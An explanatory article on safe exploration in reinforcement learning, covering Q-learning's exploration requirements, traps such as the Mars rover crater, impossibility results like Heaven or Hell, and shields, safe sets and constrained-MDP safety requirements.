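# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning and the exploration its guarantees require

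## Reinforcement learning and the danger of learning by trial

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent tries actions without being told which are right, receives a number that scores each result, and over many attempts shifts toward whatever brought high scores. Researchers have trained programs this way to play backgammon, Go and Atari games, and to control robots. Safe exploration is the part of the field that studies how to let an agent learn by trial without causing unacceptable harm in the process.

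### States, actions and rewards

At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment (such as a board position or a set of sensor readings) and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward, which is a single number, and the environment enters a new state. The agent aims for the largest total reward over the long run, so the right action now may be one that brings no immediate reward but leads to a state from which the agent can earn more later.

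The standard mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of moving to each possible next state s′. "Markov" means that these transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on the earlier history. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that this lack of memory keeps the mathematics simple. It also means that whoever describes the task must include in the state everything that affects what happens next. If a motor fails after running hot for too long, the motor's temperature has to be part of the state.

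In one textbook MDP, a robot collects empty cans in an office, and its state is its battery charge, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the charge is low, go and recharge. A search that starts with a high charge leaves the charge high with probability α and low otherwise. A search that starts with a low charge leaves it low with probability β; otherwise the battery dies and somebody has to carry the robot to its charger. Each can earns a reward of 1, and each rescue gives a reward of −3. A dead battery therefore cancels the reward from three cans, after which the robot starts again fully charged, but many real machines have no such way to recover from a failure.

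A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. "Search when high, recharge when low" is a policy for the can robot. A policy can also be random, in which case π(a | s) is the probability of choosing a in s. To compare policies, researchers use the value of a state, which is the expected total reward when the agent starts there and follows the policy. They usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, which stays finite even if the task never ends.

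Many tasks end, and can be divided into episodes. An episode is one self-contained stretch of interaction, such as a single game or a single attempt to balance a pole on a moving cart. After each episode, the environment resets to a starting state and the agent tries again, keeping what it has learned. In a simulator, a reset takes one line of code. With a physical cart, somebody has to stand the pole up again, which only works if neither the pole nor the cart has broken. A chemical plant has no natural episodes, and nobody can return it to an earlier state at will.

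The agent usually starts without knowing the transition probabilities. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes two ways to handle this. A model-based method estimates a model from experience, then uses it to compute what would happen under different choices and work out a policy. A model-free method learns a policy, or the values of actions, directly from experience. The difference matters a lot for safety, because an agent with a decent model can predict a fall it has never had, while a plain model-free agent has to fall to learn that falling is bad.

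### Why the agent has to try things

A greedy agent, which always takes the action that looks best so far, often gets stuck on a mediocre one. A standard demonstration uses 2,000 randomly generated problems, each with ten actions whose average rewards the agent does not know. Over 1,000 steps, the greedy agent found the best action in only about a third of the problems. In the others, its first tries of the best action happened to give low rewards, and it never tried that action again. Its average reward was about 1 per step, where the best possible was about 1.55.

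The remedy is exploration, which means spending some steps on actions that do not look best. The simplest method is epsilon-greedy, in which the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value with probability 1 − ε and picks an action at random with probability ε. In the ten-action test, an agent with ε = 0.1 usually found the best action sooner than one with ε = 0.01. But because it keeps picking at random on one step in ten, it can choose the best action at most 91% of the time (90% from greedy steps and 1% from random picks that happen to land on it).

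Epsilon-greedy often comes paired with Q-learning, a model-free method from 1989. The agent keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for every state and action. The entry is its current estimate of the total discounted reward it would get by taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, which took it from s to s′ and paid r, it corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

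The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. The bracket is the difference between the agent's old estimate and the one its latest experience supports, and the step size α (unrelated to the robot's battery) sets how far the entry moves to close that gap. The update uses no transition probabilities. The agent also doesn't have to behave well while it learns, because the update always assumes the best next action, whatever the agent does next.

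A proof that this works followed in 1992. The estimates converge with probability 1 to the true optimal values if the agent stores its values in a table, keeps trying every action in every state without limit, and uses step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate (their sum must be infinite and the sum of their squares finite). A programmer can arrange the step sizes, but a cleverer algorithm can't remove the need for exploration. Any method guaranteed to find the best behaviour in an arbitrary MDP needs some version of this requirement, since a state-action pair the agent neglected might have been the best. The theorem also holds only in the limit, so it gives no number of trials after which the agent may stop.

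If one of an agent's four possible moves on a square leads off a cliff, the convergence theorem requires the agent to make that move infinitely often. With ε = 0.1, each visit to the square carries a 2.5% chance of a random step off the cliff. After a hundred visits, the chance of at least one fall is about 92%.

### A video game and a rover on a slope

None of this matters in a video game. In 2015 Google DeepMind reported a Q-learning agent that used a neural network in place of the table and played 49 Atari games at roughly the level of a professional games tester. It lost many lives while learning, but each loss led only to a reset. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, use Atari as their example of an environment with a limit on how bad a mistake can be, because the agent only loses some score or takes some damage. Outside the game, they write, a badly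 chosen action may destroy the agent or leave it somewhere it can't get out of. A helicopter can hit the ground, and one excessive twisting force at a joint can permanently damage a robot arm.

The usual exploration rules don't account for this. When epsilon-greedy explores, it is as likely to pick the fatal action as any other. R-max treats every action it has not yet tried enough as if it gave the maximum reward, which steers the agent toward whatever it knows least about. More sophisticated methods may be even worse. Random actions tend to cancel out; *Reinforcement Learning* lists this "dithering" as a fault of epsilon-greedy, and researchers have built methods that follow one exploratory plan for many steps. Amodei and colleagues point out that consistently following a bad plan could do more harm than acting randomly.

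*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) uses the design limits of the Mars Science Laboratory to illustrate the problem. Operators on Earth control this rover across a signal delay of 16.6 minutes. At top speed it can drive about 20 metres before new instructions arrive, so it has to choose some of its route itself. The rover stays upright on slopes of up to 45 degrees but can climb only about 5 degrees without slipping. It can therefore roll down a 20-degree slope undamaged and be unable to climb back up, which would end the mission.

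A simulated rover explored a real elevation map of a patch of Mars, 2 km by 1 km, divided into 20-metre squares. Each exploration method drove the rover for 15,000 steps to learn the heights of the terrain. The ordinary method, which simply favours poorly mapped ground, soon got the rover stuck in a crater. The proposed method added the condition that the rover, whenever it is recalled, must be able to return to its starting point with at least a chosen probability. With that probability set at 98%, this method removed more than twice as much uncertainty about the terrain as the ordinary one (7,680 against 3,214, measured by entropy). At 70%, it removed about eleven times as much as the ordinary method.

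Here, caution unexpectedly sped up learning. The exact multiples come from a single simulated patch of ground, so they don't mean much elsewhere, but Moldovan and Abbeel also found that the safety condition let agents uncover more of randomly generated grid worlds full of small cliffs. Caution helps because a stuck rover learns nothing further. The efficiency proofs for ordinary exploration assume a communicating MDP, one in which the agent can get from any state to any other. A crater with steep walls breaks this assumption because it is a trap, a state from which the agent can never get back to good performance.

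### Safe while learning, or safe afterwards

A reinforcement learning agent can be safe after training without having been safe during it. In one small grid task, an agent has to walk from a start to a goal along the edge of a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the edge gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. Q-learning with ε = 0.1, meaning the agent picks a random move 10% of the time, learns the shortest route, which runs right along the edge. Once the random moves are switched off, this route is the best one available and the agent never falls. During learning, however, a random move occasionally takes the agent over the edge.

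Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, updates its estimates using the value of the action the agent actually takes next, even when that action is random. Its estimates for the squares near the edge therefore include the risk of a random step off the cliff. Sarsa settles on a longer route further from the cliff and collects more reward during learning than Q-learning does. It still falls in the early episodes, because it can only learn about the penalty of 100 by falling.

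Which of the two agents is safer depends on when the harm counts. If the training happens in a simulator, the falls do no damage, and what matters is the finished policy and whether the simulator resembles the world. If the training happens on a machine that somebody has to repair, the early falls may be the whole problem. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines the field's goal as maximising reward while satisfying safety constraints during both training and deployment.

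An agent can be safe during training but unsafe afterward, or the reverse, so readers of a safety claim should check which period it covers. Q-learning on the cliff learns a safe policy but acts unsafely while learning it. Conversely, if a supervisor catches every mistake during training, the agent may never learn to avoid those mistakes, leaving a final policy that is safe only while the supervisor stays. Much of the work that Kushwaha and colleagues survey uses the constrained MDP, which adds a separate cost whose expected total must stay below a limit. A proof that the final policy respects this limit does not show that the policies used during training did.

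### A named problem, and two families of answers

The phrase "safe exploration" is at least as old as the title of a 2008 conference paper by Hans and three co-authors. In 2012, Moldovan and Abbeel objected that most existing exploration methods ignored safety, and that the researchers behind them presented the assumption that an agent can always recover as a harmless technicality, when it rarely holds in practice. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues, most of them then at Google Brain or OpenAI, listed safe exploration among five practical problems in AI safety and called it arguably the most studied of the five. Their running example was an office cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

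They also gave a reason for optimism, which is that a designer can often say in advance which experiments are dangerous. Someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and it takes very little knowledge of tigers to see which is safer. Engineers build in this kind of knowledge by hand. For example, a robot helicopter can carry a fixed routine that takes over from the learned policy and gains altitude whenever the helicopter gets too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. An agent that runs a power grid can probably fail in too many ways for anyone to list.

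Two families of methods are designed to do the same job more systematically. A shield checks the agent's actions against a model of the environment and blocks or replaces any that the model marks as unsafe. The helicopter's altitude routine is a crude early version of a shield that uses one hand-written rule instead of a model.

A safe set contains the states, actions or settings certified as safe using current data. The agent explores inside this set, and what it learns there can justify enlarging it. Amodei and colleagues describe the simplest case, in which a quadcopter flies high enough to try any action because a person or another policy will have time to rescue it.

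## Why safety proofs assume enough exploration, and when that fails

Shields and safe sets often come with proofs, and a proof about a learning agent rests on an assumption about the data the agent will collect. Ju and Lan (2025), in *Auto-exploration for online reinforcement learning*, observe that existing algorithms for tasks with finitely many states and actions assume "sufficient exploration" of both. Across the wider literature, that phrase can stand for four different conditions:

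- The agent tries every action in every state without limit.
- The agent can undo every mistake, either by finding its own way back or because somebody resets it.
- The agent samples dangerous actions until it has detected them.
- The agent can gather enough informative data inside the region it already knows to be safe.

### Trying everything, and being able to get there

An agent's estimate of what an action does is in effect an average over the times it has tried that action, so the error shrinks as the tries add up. The convergence theorem for Q-learning relies on this and assumes unlimited tries. But Ju and Lan point out that, outside a simulator, an agent can influence its next state but can't choose it, so giving every action a positive probability doesn't guarantee that the agent reaches every state. Many proofs account for this difficulty with a constant that measures how hard the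 states are to reach. The constant often depends on how the algorithm happens to behave, and it can be arbitrarily large.

If an agent can undo every mistake, it will visit every state infinitely often as long as it keeps trying every action in the states it returns to. *Variance Driven Exploration* (2026) proves this for communicating MDPs, where there is a route from any state to any other. When the agent keeps trying every action in a state, it also keeps visiting every state those actions can lead to. No action therefore leads out of the group of states it visits infinitely often, and in a communicating MDP a group with no exits must contain every state. The argument fails if there is a trap like the Martian crater, because the trap is a group with no exits that doesn't contain every state.

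Hamza and Chen (2026), in *Achieving ε⁻² Sample Complexity for Single-Loop Actor-Critic under Minimal Assumptions*, prove that if no policy connects all the states in both directions, no algorithm can visit every state infinitely often in a single run. Their convergence result requires that a policy that connects the states this way exists, but the agent doesn't have to find it. This condition on the environment is about as weak as it can be, but no algorithm can make it true. The result also requires the policy that collects the data to give every action a positive probability in every state, including states at the edge of a cliff.

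If the environment resets to a starting state after each episode, the agent doesn't need a way out of a trap, because the trap can ruin at most one episode. Bounded rewards provide similar protection in bandit problems, where the agent chooses repeatedly among a few options and has no lasting state to damage. Liaw and Plaut (2025) explain in *Learning When Not to Learn* that if one bad choice can do only limited harm, enough good choices will eventually make up for it.

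The guarantee that recoverability allows is usually a bound on regret, the total reward lost compared with a reference policy (normally the best one). If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, the average loss per step goes to zero. For communicating MDPs, these bounds typically contain the diameter, which is the expected travel time by the quickest route between the two states that are furthest apart. A trap makes the diameter infinite, so the bound no longer limits regret.

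*Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) relaxes this condition less than its title suggests, because it still assumes that the agent can get back to its starting state from every state it can reach, which excludes traps. The paper deals with states that a designer has listed but the agent can never reach. In the Atari game Breakout, for example, a wall of bricks with a hole in the middle is a valid image, but no play leads to it from a solid wall. Optimistic algorithms assign such unseen states the maximum reward and keep trying to reach them, so their regret grows in proportion to time. The proposed algorithm learns to stop trying.

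*Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (2026) avoids several usual assumptions, including a communicating MDP and known lower bounds on how often the agent visits each state. In its analysis, the agent still visits every reachable state-action pair sufficiently often. This remains a problem for safety because a fatal action is usually reachable.

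A safe-set method has to avoid exactly those visits, so its data must come from states it has already certified. The safety proof in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) is a short induction. Each state s has an unknown safety score g(s), which must not fall below a threshold h. The agent starts in states known to be safe. From its measurements it computes a lower bound l(s′) on the score of a certified state s′, and it admits a new state s only if

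l(s′) − L · distance(s, s′) ≥ h,

where L is the Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the score can change per unit of distance. If L is 2 and the lower bound at s′ is 1 above the threshold, every state within a distance of 0.5 qualifies. The agent then stays safe at every step with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the chance that the measurement bounds fail somewhere.

This induction holds even if the agent never explores. Sufficient exploration matters for the other usual guarantee, that the safe set will grow until it contains a good policy. If the certified states score only just above the threshold, no number of measurements inside the set will certify their neighbours, so the agent stays safe but may never find a good policy.

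### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) shows with a small example that some such assumption is unavoidable. An agent has two actions and has tried neither. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which.

Suppose Heaven gives a reward of 1 per step and Hell gives 0, and the agent picks action 1 with probability p. If action 1 leads to Heaven, the expected regret over T steps is (1 − p)T. If it leads to Hell, the expected regret is pT. Whatever p is, one of these is at least T/2, so no learner can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T. A better algorithm or a faster computer doesn't help, because the agent can only find out where an action leads by taking it, and it can't undo that choice.

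Plaut and colleagues group earlier work by how it avoids the problem in the example. Some methods assume that the agent can recover from errors, some give it prior knowledge, and some let it ask for help. Their own algorithm takes the third approach and lets the agent ask a mentor.

A safe option to do nothing also helps, but only with further knowledge. Liaw and Plaut study an agent that sees an input in each round and either follows an existing policy or abstains for a reward of 0. The policy works well on one familiar input. Its reward can fall without limit as inputs get further from that one, but by at most L per unit of distance. They prove that if the inputs are spread widely enough, an agent that always follows the policy in the first round can have infinite expected regret.

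Caution also fails when every input is unfamiliar. If all T inputs lie at distance T from the familiar one, following the policy might earn 1 each time or lose about LT at once, and the agent can't find out which by abstaining. Abstaining forever may forgo a total reward of T, while trying even once risks a loss of the same order. The paper's algorithm follows the policy only when the input is not too unfamiliar and the evidence doesn't already show harm. Its regret grows more slowly than time for any fixed distribution of inputs. The bound worsens exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so it means little for inputs such as camera images.

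### An agent that has to try everything

Researchers can avoid the Heaven or Hell problem on paper by judging an agent only from its current position onward. Plaut and colleagues note that an agent in Hell then counts as a success, since every action there is equally good. Asymptotic optimality is a standard of this kind. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that it leaves very little room for caution, even though it sounds lenient.

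Their setting is much wider than an MDP. The environment can be any process whose probabilities a computer can calculate, nobody resets the agent, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is its expected discounted future reward, rescaled so that receiving the maximum reward forever has value 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the gap between its value and the best value still available to it shrinks to zero with probability 1. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) had already described one such agent, a mathematical construction that explores more when it expects to learn more.

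The theorem also assumes that, in the true environment, no course of action brings the agent's value arbitrarily close to 1 (the No Heaven Assumption). An agent that knew it would collect nearly the maximum forever could stop exploring without losing value.

The proof starts by showing that an asymptotically optimal agent must try everything infinitely often. Suppose a button repeatedly comes within the agent's reach, and the agent presses it 99 times and then never again. Now imagine a second environment that is identical except that the hundredth press brings maximum reward forever. The agent never presses a hundredth time, so its experience and behaviour are the same in both environments. But in the second, a value of 1 is available every time the button is in reach, while the agent's actual value stays below 1 by some margin. The agent is therefore not asymptotically optimal there, which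 contradicts the assumption. The same argument works for any number of presses, and for any computable plan of fixed length that starts from a recognisable, recurring situation.

Suppose one such plan destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time. The agent carries out this plan infinitely often, and each attempt multiplies its chance of survival by at most 1 − ε. If ε is 1%, the agent has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 attempts and zero probability of surviving infinitely many. The theorem applies to any event defined by the agent's history of actions, observations and rewards, not only destruction. With probability 1, either the event happens or it becomes inaccessible, meaning that for any fixed probability above zero, the agent eventually stops having opportunities to bring the event about with at least that probability.

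Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer reach its own destruction. The word would be odd for a chess program, which never could, but it fits a capable agent in the physical world better because so many ordinary objects are dangerous. They give the example of pens, which are a concern in mental hospitals. The theorem covers infinite time and gives no timetable, so an operator may well retire the agent before anything happens.

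Weakening the goal a little doesn't help much. A weakly asymptotically optimal agent has to close the gap with optimal performance only on average over time. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for such an agent, every event either happens or stops being regularly accessible, meaning that opportunities for it no longer make up a positive share of all time steps in the long run. The agent can therefore avoid a dangerous event forever only if opportunities for it become more and more rare.

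The proof no longer holds under larger concessions. An agent that is allowed a fixed shortfall can ignore the imagined hundredth press. If its value is already 0.95 and it only has to come within 0.1 of the best, it can meet that requirement without pressing the button. The proof also assumes that the agent treats every computable environment as possible. A designer who restricts the agent to finite MDPs rules out most of the imagined heavens, but agents built for low regret in communicating MDPs are still known to enter traps.

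A Bayes-optimal agent, which maximises expected reward under its own beliefs, can stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a safe action always pays 0.5. A second action pays 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, and the agent assigns a probability of one half to that time never coming. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875, more than the 0.5 from playing safe. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, another attempt is worth at most about 0.46, so the agent never tries again and never learns whether the action has started to pay. But the agent's caution comes entirely from its initial beliefs, and if these favour trying an action that turns out to be fatal, the agent will try it.

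Cohen and colleagues' own proposal lowers the goal to doing at least as well as a mentor, who does the exploring.

### Keeping a way home

Moldovan and Abbeel kept ordinary exploration but restricted where it may lead. They call a communicating environment "ergodic", a term other researchers reserve for the stronger condition that the agent keeps returning to every state under every policy. Most physical systems are not communicating because they break before anybody has explored much. Requiring certainty that the agent can return would be too strict, since there is nearly always a tiny chance that a run of bad luck will wreck the machine.

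Their condition for the Mars rover, that it can return home with at least a chosen probability δ, allows for this. The agent has a belief about which MDP it is in. It follows an exploration policy until an operator recalls it at a random time, then switches to a return policy. The exploration policy is δ-safe if a single return policy brings the agent home with probability at least δ, averaged over the belief, the agent's movements and the recall time.

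The paper shows with small counterexamples that simpler definitions of safety fail. Requiring only that a way back exists is too weak. If the way home is equally likely to be the upper or the lower path, and the wrong one is fatal, a way back certainly exists, but an agent that doesn't know which path to take is in danger. Planning with the average of the possible environments is also misleading. Suppose a door is either permanently locked or always open, with equal probability. A planner that uses the average treats each push as having a 50% chance of success, so it expects to get through after a few pushes. The true chance of getting through is 50% however often the agent pushes.

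Safe-set methods can lose information by marking each state or action as safe or unsafe instead of judging whole policies. The same action in the same state can belong to both a safe policy and an unsafe one, because the danger depends on what the agent does later and how often.

Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this by turning a standard logic problem into a map. The problem is to decide whether a formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. On the map, each passage is open only if the matching variable is true, and the agent considers all assignments equally likely. A way home exists with positive probability exactly when the formula has a solution, so an efficient test for safe policies would also solve the logic problem efficiently.

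They avoid this by computing a lower bound on the chance of getting home. They replace the belief with its average MDP and subtract a penalty at each step, which is larger where the agent is less sure what its action will do. The average alone would be too optimistic, like the planner at the door, but they prove that the penalty more than offsets this optimism. Planning then takes two standard steps. The agent first finds the best return policy, then the most informative exploration policy whose penalised chance of return is at least δ.

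The method is overly cautious. In one of the paper's grid worlds, it overestimated the risk of getting stuck by a factor of two. Requiring that the agent be certain to get back ruled out exploration altogether. The method was also slower in the Mars test, where planning at δ = 98% took about 5.9 seconds per step, against 1.6 for the unsafe method. Without the penalty, when the way home was checked against the average MDP alone, the rover did as badly as the unsafe one, even at δ = 98%.

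The guarantee is only as reliable as the agent's belief about its environment. Here the belief started from orbital height maps, and the simulated rover could measure nearby slopes before driving onto them. If it couldn't learn about slopes from a distance, it would have had to find out which ones were too steep by getting stuck on them.

### Finding dangerous actions by taking them

In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) ask how many bad experiences an agent with no prior knowledge needs to learn to act safely. They start with K slot machines, M of which are unsafe. After each pull, the agent observes a damage signal, which is 1 for damage and 0 for none. The simplest rule is to drop a machine for good the first time it does damage, which never discards a perfectly safe machine.

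They state their exploration assumption openly. The agent must follow a λ-soft strategy, which picks each remaining machine with probability at least λ divided by the number of machines remaining. If every unsafe machine does damage with probability at least μ_low per pull, the expected time until the agent has found them all is at most

(M + (K − M) log(M + 1)) / (λ μ_low).

If two of ten machines are unsafe and each does damage on one pull in ten, an agent that chooses uniformly at random (λ = 1) has a bound of about 108 pulls. It suffers damage exactly twice. If the unsafe machines do damage only once in a thousand pulls, the bound rises to about 10,800, so the rarest dangers take the longest to detect.

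Finding every unsafe machine takes finite time because it is easier than finding the best machine. One damaging pull shows that a machine is unsafe, whereas ranking two machines with nearly equal rewards takes many pulls.

Identifying unsafe machines is harder if the operator tolerates some damage, say on up to 10% of pulls, because one bad pull no longer shows that a machine is unsafe. The agent instead keeps a running statistical test for each machine, and drops the machine once the evidence for a damage rate of 10% outweighs the evidence for a somewhat lower rate by a set factor. The failure tolerance α limits the chance of wrongly dropping a safe machine, and the slack ε sets the difference between the two rates.

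With α = 5% and ε = 5 percentage points, the bound on the expected number of pulls needed to detect an unsafe machine is about 146. Raising α to 20% lowers the bound to about 79, but the agent may then discard up to a fifth of the safe machines. Halving ε with α at 5% raises the bound to about 730. A larger ε speeds up detection, but the test has no guarantee for machines whose damage rate falls between the two rates. In simulations with 1,000 machines, higher tolerance also led to fewer pulls of unsafe machines and more safe machines discarded.

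In an MDP, damage can come several steps after the action that made it inevitable. Castellano and colleagues have the agent mark a state-action pair as unsafe if it causes damage directly or leads to a state where every action is already marked. The expected number of samples the agent needs to mark every unsafe pair is again finite. It grows with the number of pairs and the length of the delay, and as the rarest transition becomes less likely.

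This proof assumes that the agent can sample any state-action pair on request. A simulator allows that, but a robot in a crater can't try an action at the rim without first getting there. Castellano and colleagues acknowledge that, for a method without a model, "unsafe events during training are unavoidable". They limit the number of such events, which helps if each causes only minor damage, but not if the first one destroys the agent.

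Their robot experiment shows how large that number can be. A simulated robot spent two million episodes learning where the walls and an obstacle were, and each episode ended in a collision or after 100 steps. A Q-learning agent that used this knowledge then reached its goal in all 100 test runs, while an ordinary Q-learning agent reached it in about half after 20,000 training episodes. The comparison doesn't count the two million episodes needed to gain the first agent's knowledge.

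However, an agent may not need to find every dangerous action. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021), in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, consider a controller whose preferred action in each state comes from a fixed nominal policy. A learned constraint forbids some actions, and the controller takes the permitted action closest to the preferred one. The constraint therefore only has to be right about the dangerous actions that the controller would otherwise choose.

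Suppose the preferred thrust of a hovering vehicle is 0.5 and any thrust below 0.6 eventually leads to a crash. The best safe choice is 0.6. The constraint must exclude thrusts from 0.4 up to 0.6, because they are unsafe and at least as close to 0.5 as 0.6 is. Whether it also excludes 0.1 doesn't matter, because the controller would never pick 0.1 while 0.6 is available. Massiani and colleagues call the unsafe actions that compete with the best safe one the critical set. They prove that a constraint which permits the best safe actions produces the right behaviour exactly when it excludes the whole critical set. Finding this set doesn't require random exploration, because as long as the constraint permits a critical action, the controller will tend to choose it and discover that it is unsafe.

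In a simulation of a simple hovering vehicle, 20 short episodes with 196 samples were enough to learn a useful constraint, though the vehicle crashed four times during learning. The constraint missed 43% of the safe state-action pairs, but the resulting actions differed from the best safe ones by only 2% of the control range on average.

The saving depends on the fixed nominal policy. When Massiani and colleagues replaced it with uniformly random actions, every dangerous action available in a still-recoverable state became critical, and the learner again had to map the whole boundary. A reinforcement learning agent falls between these two cases because its policy, and with it the critical set, changes as it learns. They leave open how many samples such an agent would need. Their analysis also assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, and their learning procedure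 returns the vehicle to a usable state after each crash.

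## Deciding what counts as safe and what is known beforehand

Before the agent starts, somebody has to write down a safety requirement that establishes whether, for example, the four crashes during learning in the hovering-vehicle simulation are acceptable. The operator also has to list what they already know about the environment, because this determines which methods can meet the requirement.

### Three requirements

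The strictest requirement is that the agent never enters an unsafe state. If U is the set of unsafe states, Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, accept only policies for which

Pr(s_t is in U at some step t) = 0.

This also rules out some states outside U. A car heading for a wall too fast to stop hasn't crashed yet, but no action can prevent the crash. Xiong and colleagues call a state potentially unsafe if every action there might lead toward an unsafe state, and the agent has to avoid these states too. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) requires the agent's policy to stay safe indefinitely, so the agent can't meet the requirement by stopping the run just before a violation.

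A more lenient requirement allows failure with probability at most δ:

Pr(s_t is in U at some step t) ≤ δ.

The third requirement is the one in a constrained MDP, where the expected total cost must stay below a limit d. If c(s, a) is the cost of taking action a in state s, this means

E[c(s₀, a₀) + γc(s₁, a₁) + γ²c(s₂, a₂) + …] ≤ d.

The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that stay within the limit. A constrained MDP can have several such limits, including one on the probability of failure. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) sets the cost to 1 for a failure, which ends the episode, and to 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the expected total cost then equals the probability of failure.

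For other costs, a policy can have a low average and still cause rare disasters. Suppose a delivery robot may do at most $25 of damage per trip on average. Policy A scrapes the walls and does $20 of damage on every trip. Policy B does $10 of damage with probability 99% and $1,000 with probability 1%, so its expected damage is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $19.90. Both policies meet the limit, and B's expected damage is slightly lower, but over 100 trips B has a 63% chance of at least one $1,000 accident. If such an accident destroys the robot, the operator should limit the probability of an accident rather than the average damage.

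An episode can also meet a limit on total cost while containing an unsafe step. Suppose a cost of up to 0.5 per step is safe, and the operator turns this into a limit of 5 for a ten-step episode. Nine steps at 0.4 and one at 1.0 add up to 4.6, which is within the limit even though one step has twice the safe cost. Xiong and colleagues avoid this by adding up only the amount by which each step exceeds the safe level, so low-cost steps can't offset high-cost ones.

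An operator can also require the total cost to stay within the limit in every episode, not just on average. This rules out policy B. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023) show in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that such a limit is equivalent to a limit on each step that changes as the agent spends its budget. If the robot has already done $15 of damage on a trip, its next step may do at most $10. The agent may reach a state where every action costs more than the remaining budget, so Wachi and colleagues assume an emergency stop that returns it to its starting state from anywhere. The equivalence doesn't cover limits on expected cost, which they regard as a milder notion of safety.

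### Every step, every episode or only at the end

A safety requirement also has to specify the period it covers. If an agent is safe with probability 99.9% at each step and the risks are independent, it has a 63% chance of at least one violation in 1,000 steps. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, warn that an agent with only a per-step guarantee will take a dangerous action if it runs for long enough. They instead guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never takes a dangerous action during the whole run.

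A limit on expected cost usually applies to each episode, so the policy the agent chooses before an episode must have an expected cost within the limit. Some papers give a weaker guarantee that bounds only the average over training. If the limit is 25, an agent whose policies have an expected cost of 40 in half the episodes and 10 in the other half meets this weaker guarantee. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* notes that most theoretical guarantees for constrained MDPs hold only after convergence or only in expectation, and that neither is enough when a single violation can do damage.

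### Why the agent has to know something

In the Heaven or Hell example, an agent without prior knowledge can't ensure that even its first action is safe. For the same reason, Roderick and colleagues give their agent a safe seed, a set of states and actions known to be safe. Even if the first action turns out to be safe, the agent learns nothing from it about the next untried action unless it knows how the two are related.

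Roderick and colleagues give the agent this relation as an analogy. A tightrope walker can practise on a rope a few feet off the ground because the same movement has the same effect on a high rope. Formally, the agent knows which outcomes of one action correspond to which outcomes of another, and has a bound on how much their probabilities differ. It can then learn about a dangerous action by trying a safe one. The safety proof fails if the bound is wrong. With a correct bound the agent stays safe, but it may be stuck with a poor policy forever if the safe region contains nothing similar enough to practise on.

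Their agent also needs to know a lower bound τ on the probability of every possible transition. If τ is 1%, a possible outcome has less than a 0.1% chance of staying unseen in 700 tries. Without a known τ, no number of tries can rule out a rare fall.

An agent without this knowledge can still limit its violations. The algorithm of Xiong and colleagues starts by treating every action as safe and learns from the violations that follow. Over T steps in an environment with S states, its total excess cost grows roughly as √(ST), and they prove that no algorithm can do better in general. The average excess per step therefore goes to zero, though the total may keep growing. If the cost of every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by a clear margin, the total stays almost constant.

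The table lists what an operator may know and which methods this permits.

| Prior knowledge | Methods it permits | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full model (transition probabilities, rewards and costs) | Computing the best policy under a cost limit, or a shield, before the agent acts | The model may be wrong |
| Transition graph (which next states are possible) and the unsafe states | Working backward from the unsafe states to find actions that can't lead to them | The graph may leave out a possible transition |
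| Safe seed | Exploring inside the seed | The agent learns nothing about the safety of other states |
| Safe seed plus smoothness constants or analogies | Growing a safe set | A wrong constant may certify an unsafe state |
| Backup controller or emergency stop | Exploring freely until the controller has to take over | It may take over too late |
| Safe baseline policy with a known margin below the cost limit | Methods that keep every policy's expected cost below the limit | Single episodes can still exceed the limit |
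| Simulator | Trying any action in any state without real harm | The simulator may differ from the real system |
| Only a signal when the agent fails | Safety critics and most primal-dual methods | The agent has to fail in order to learn |

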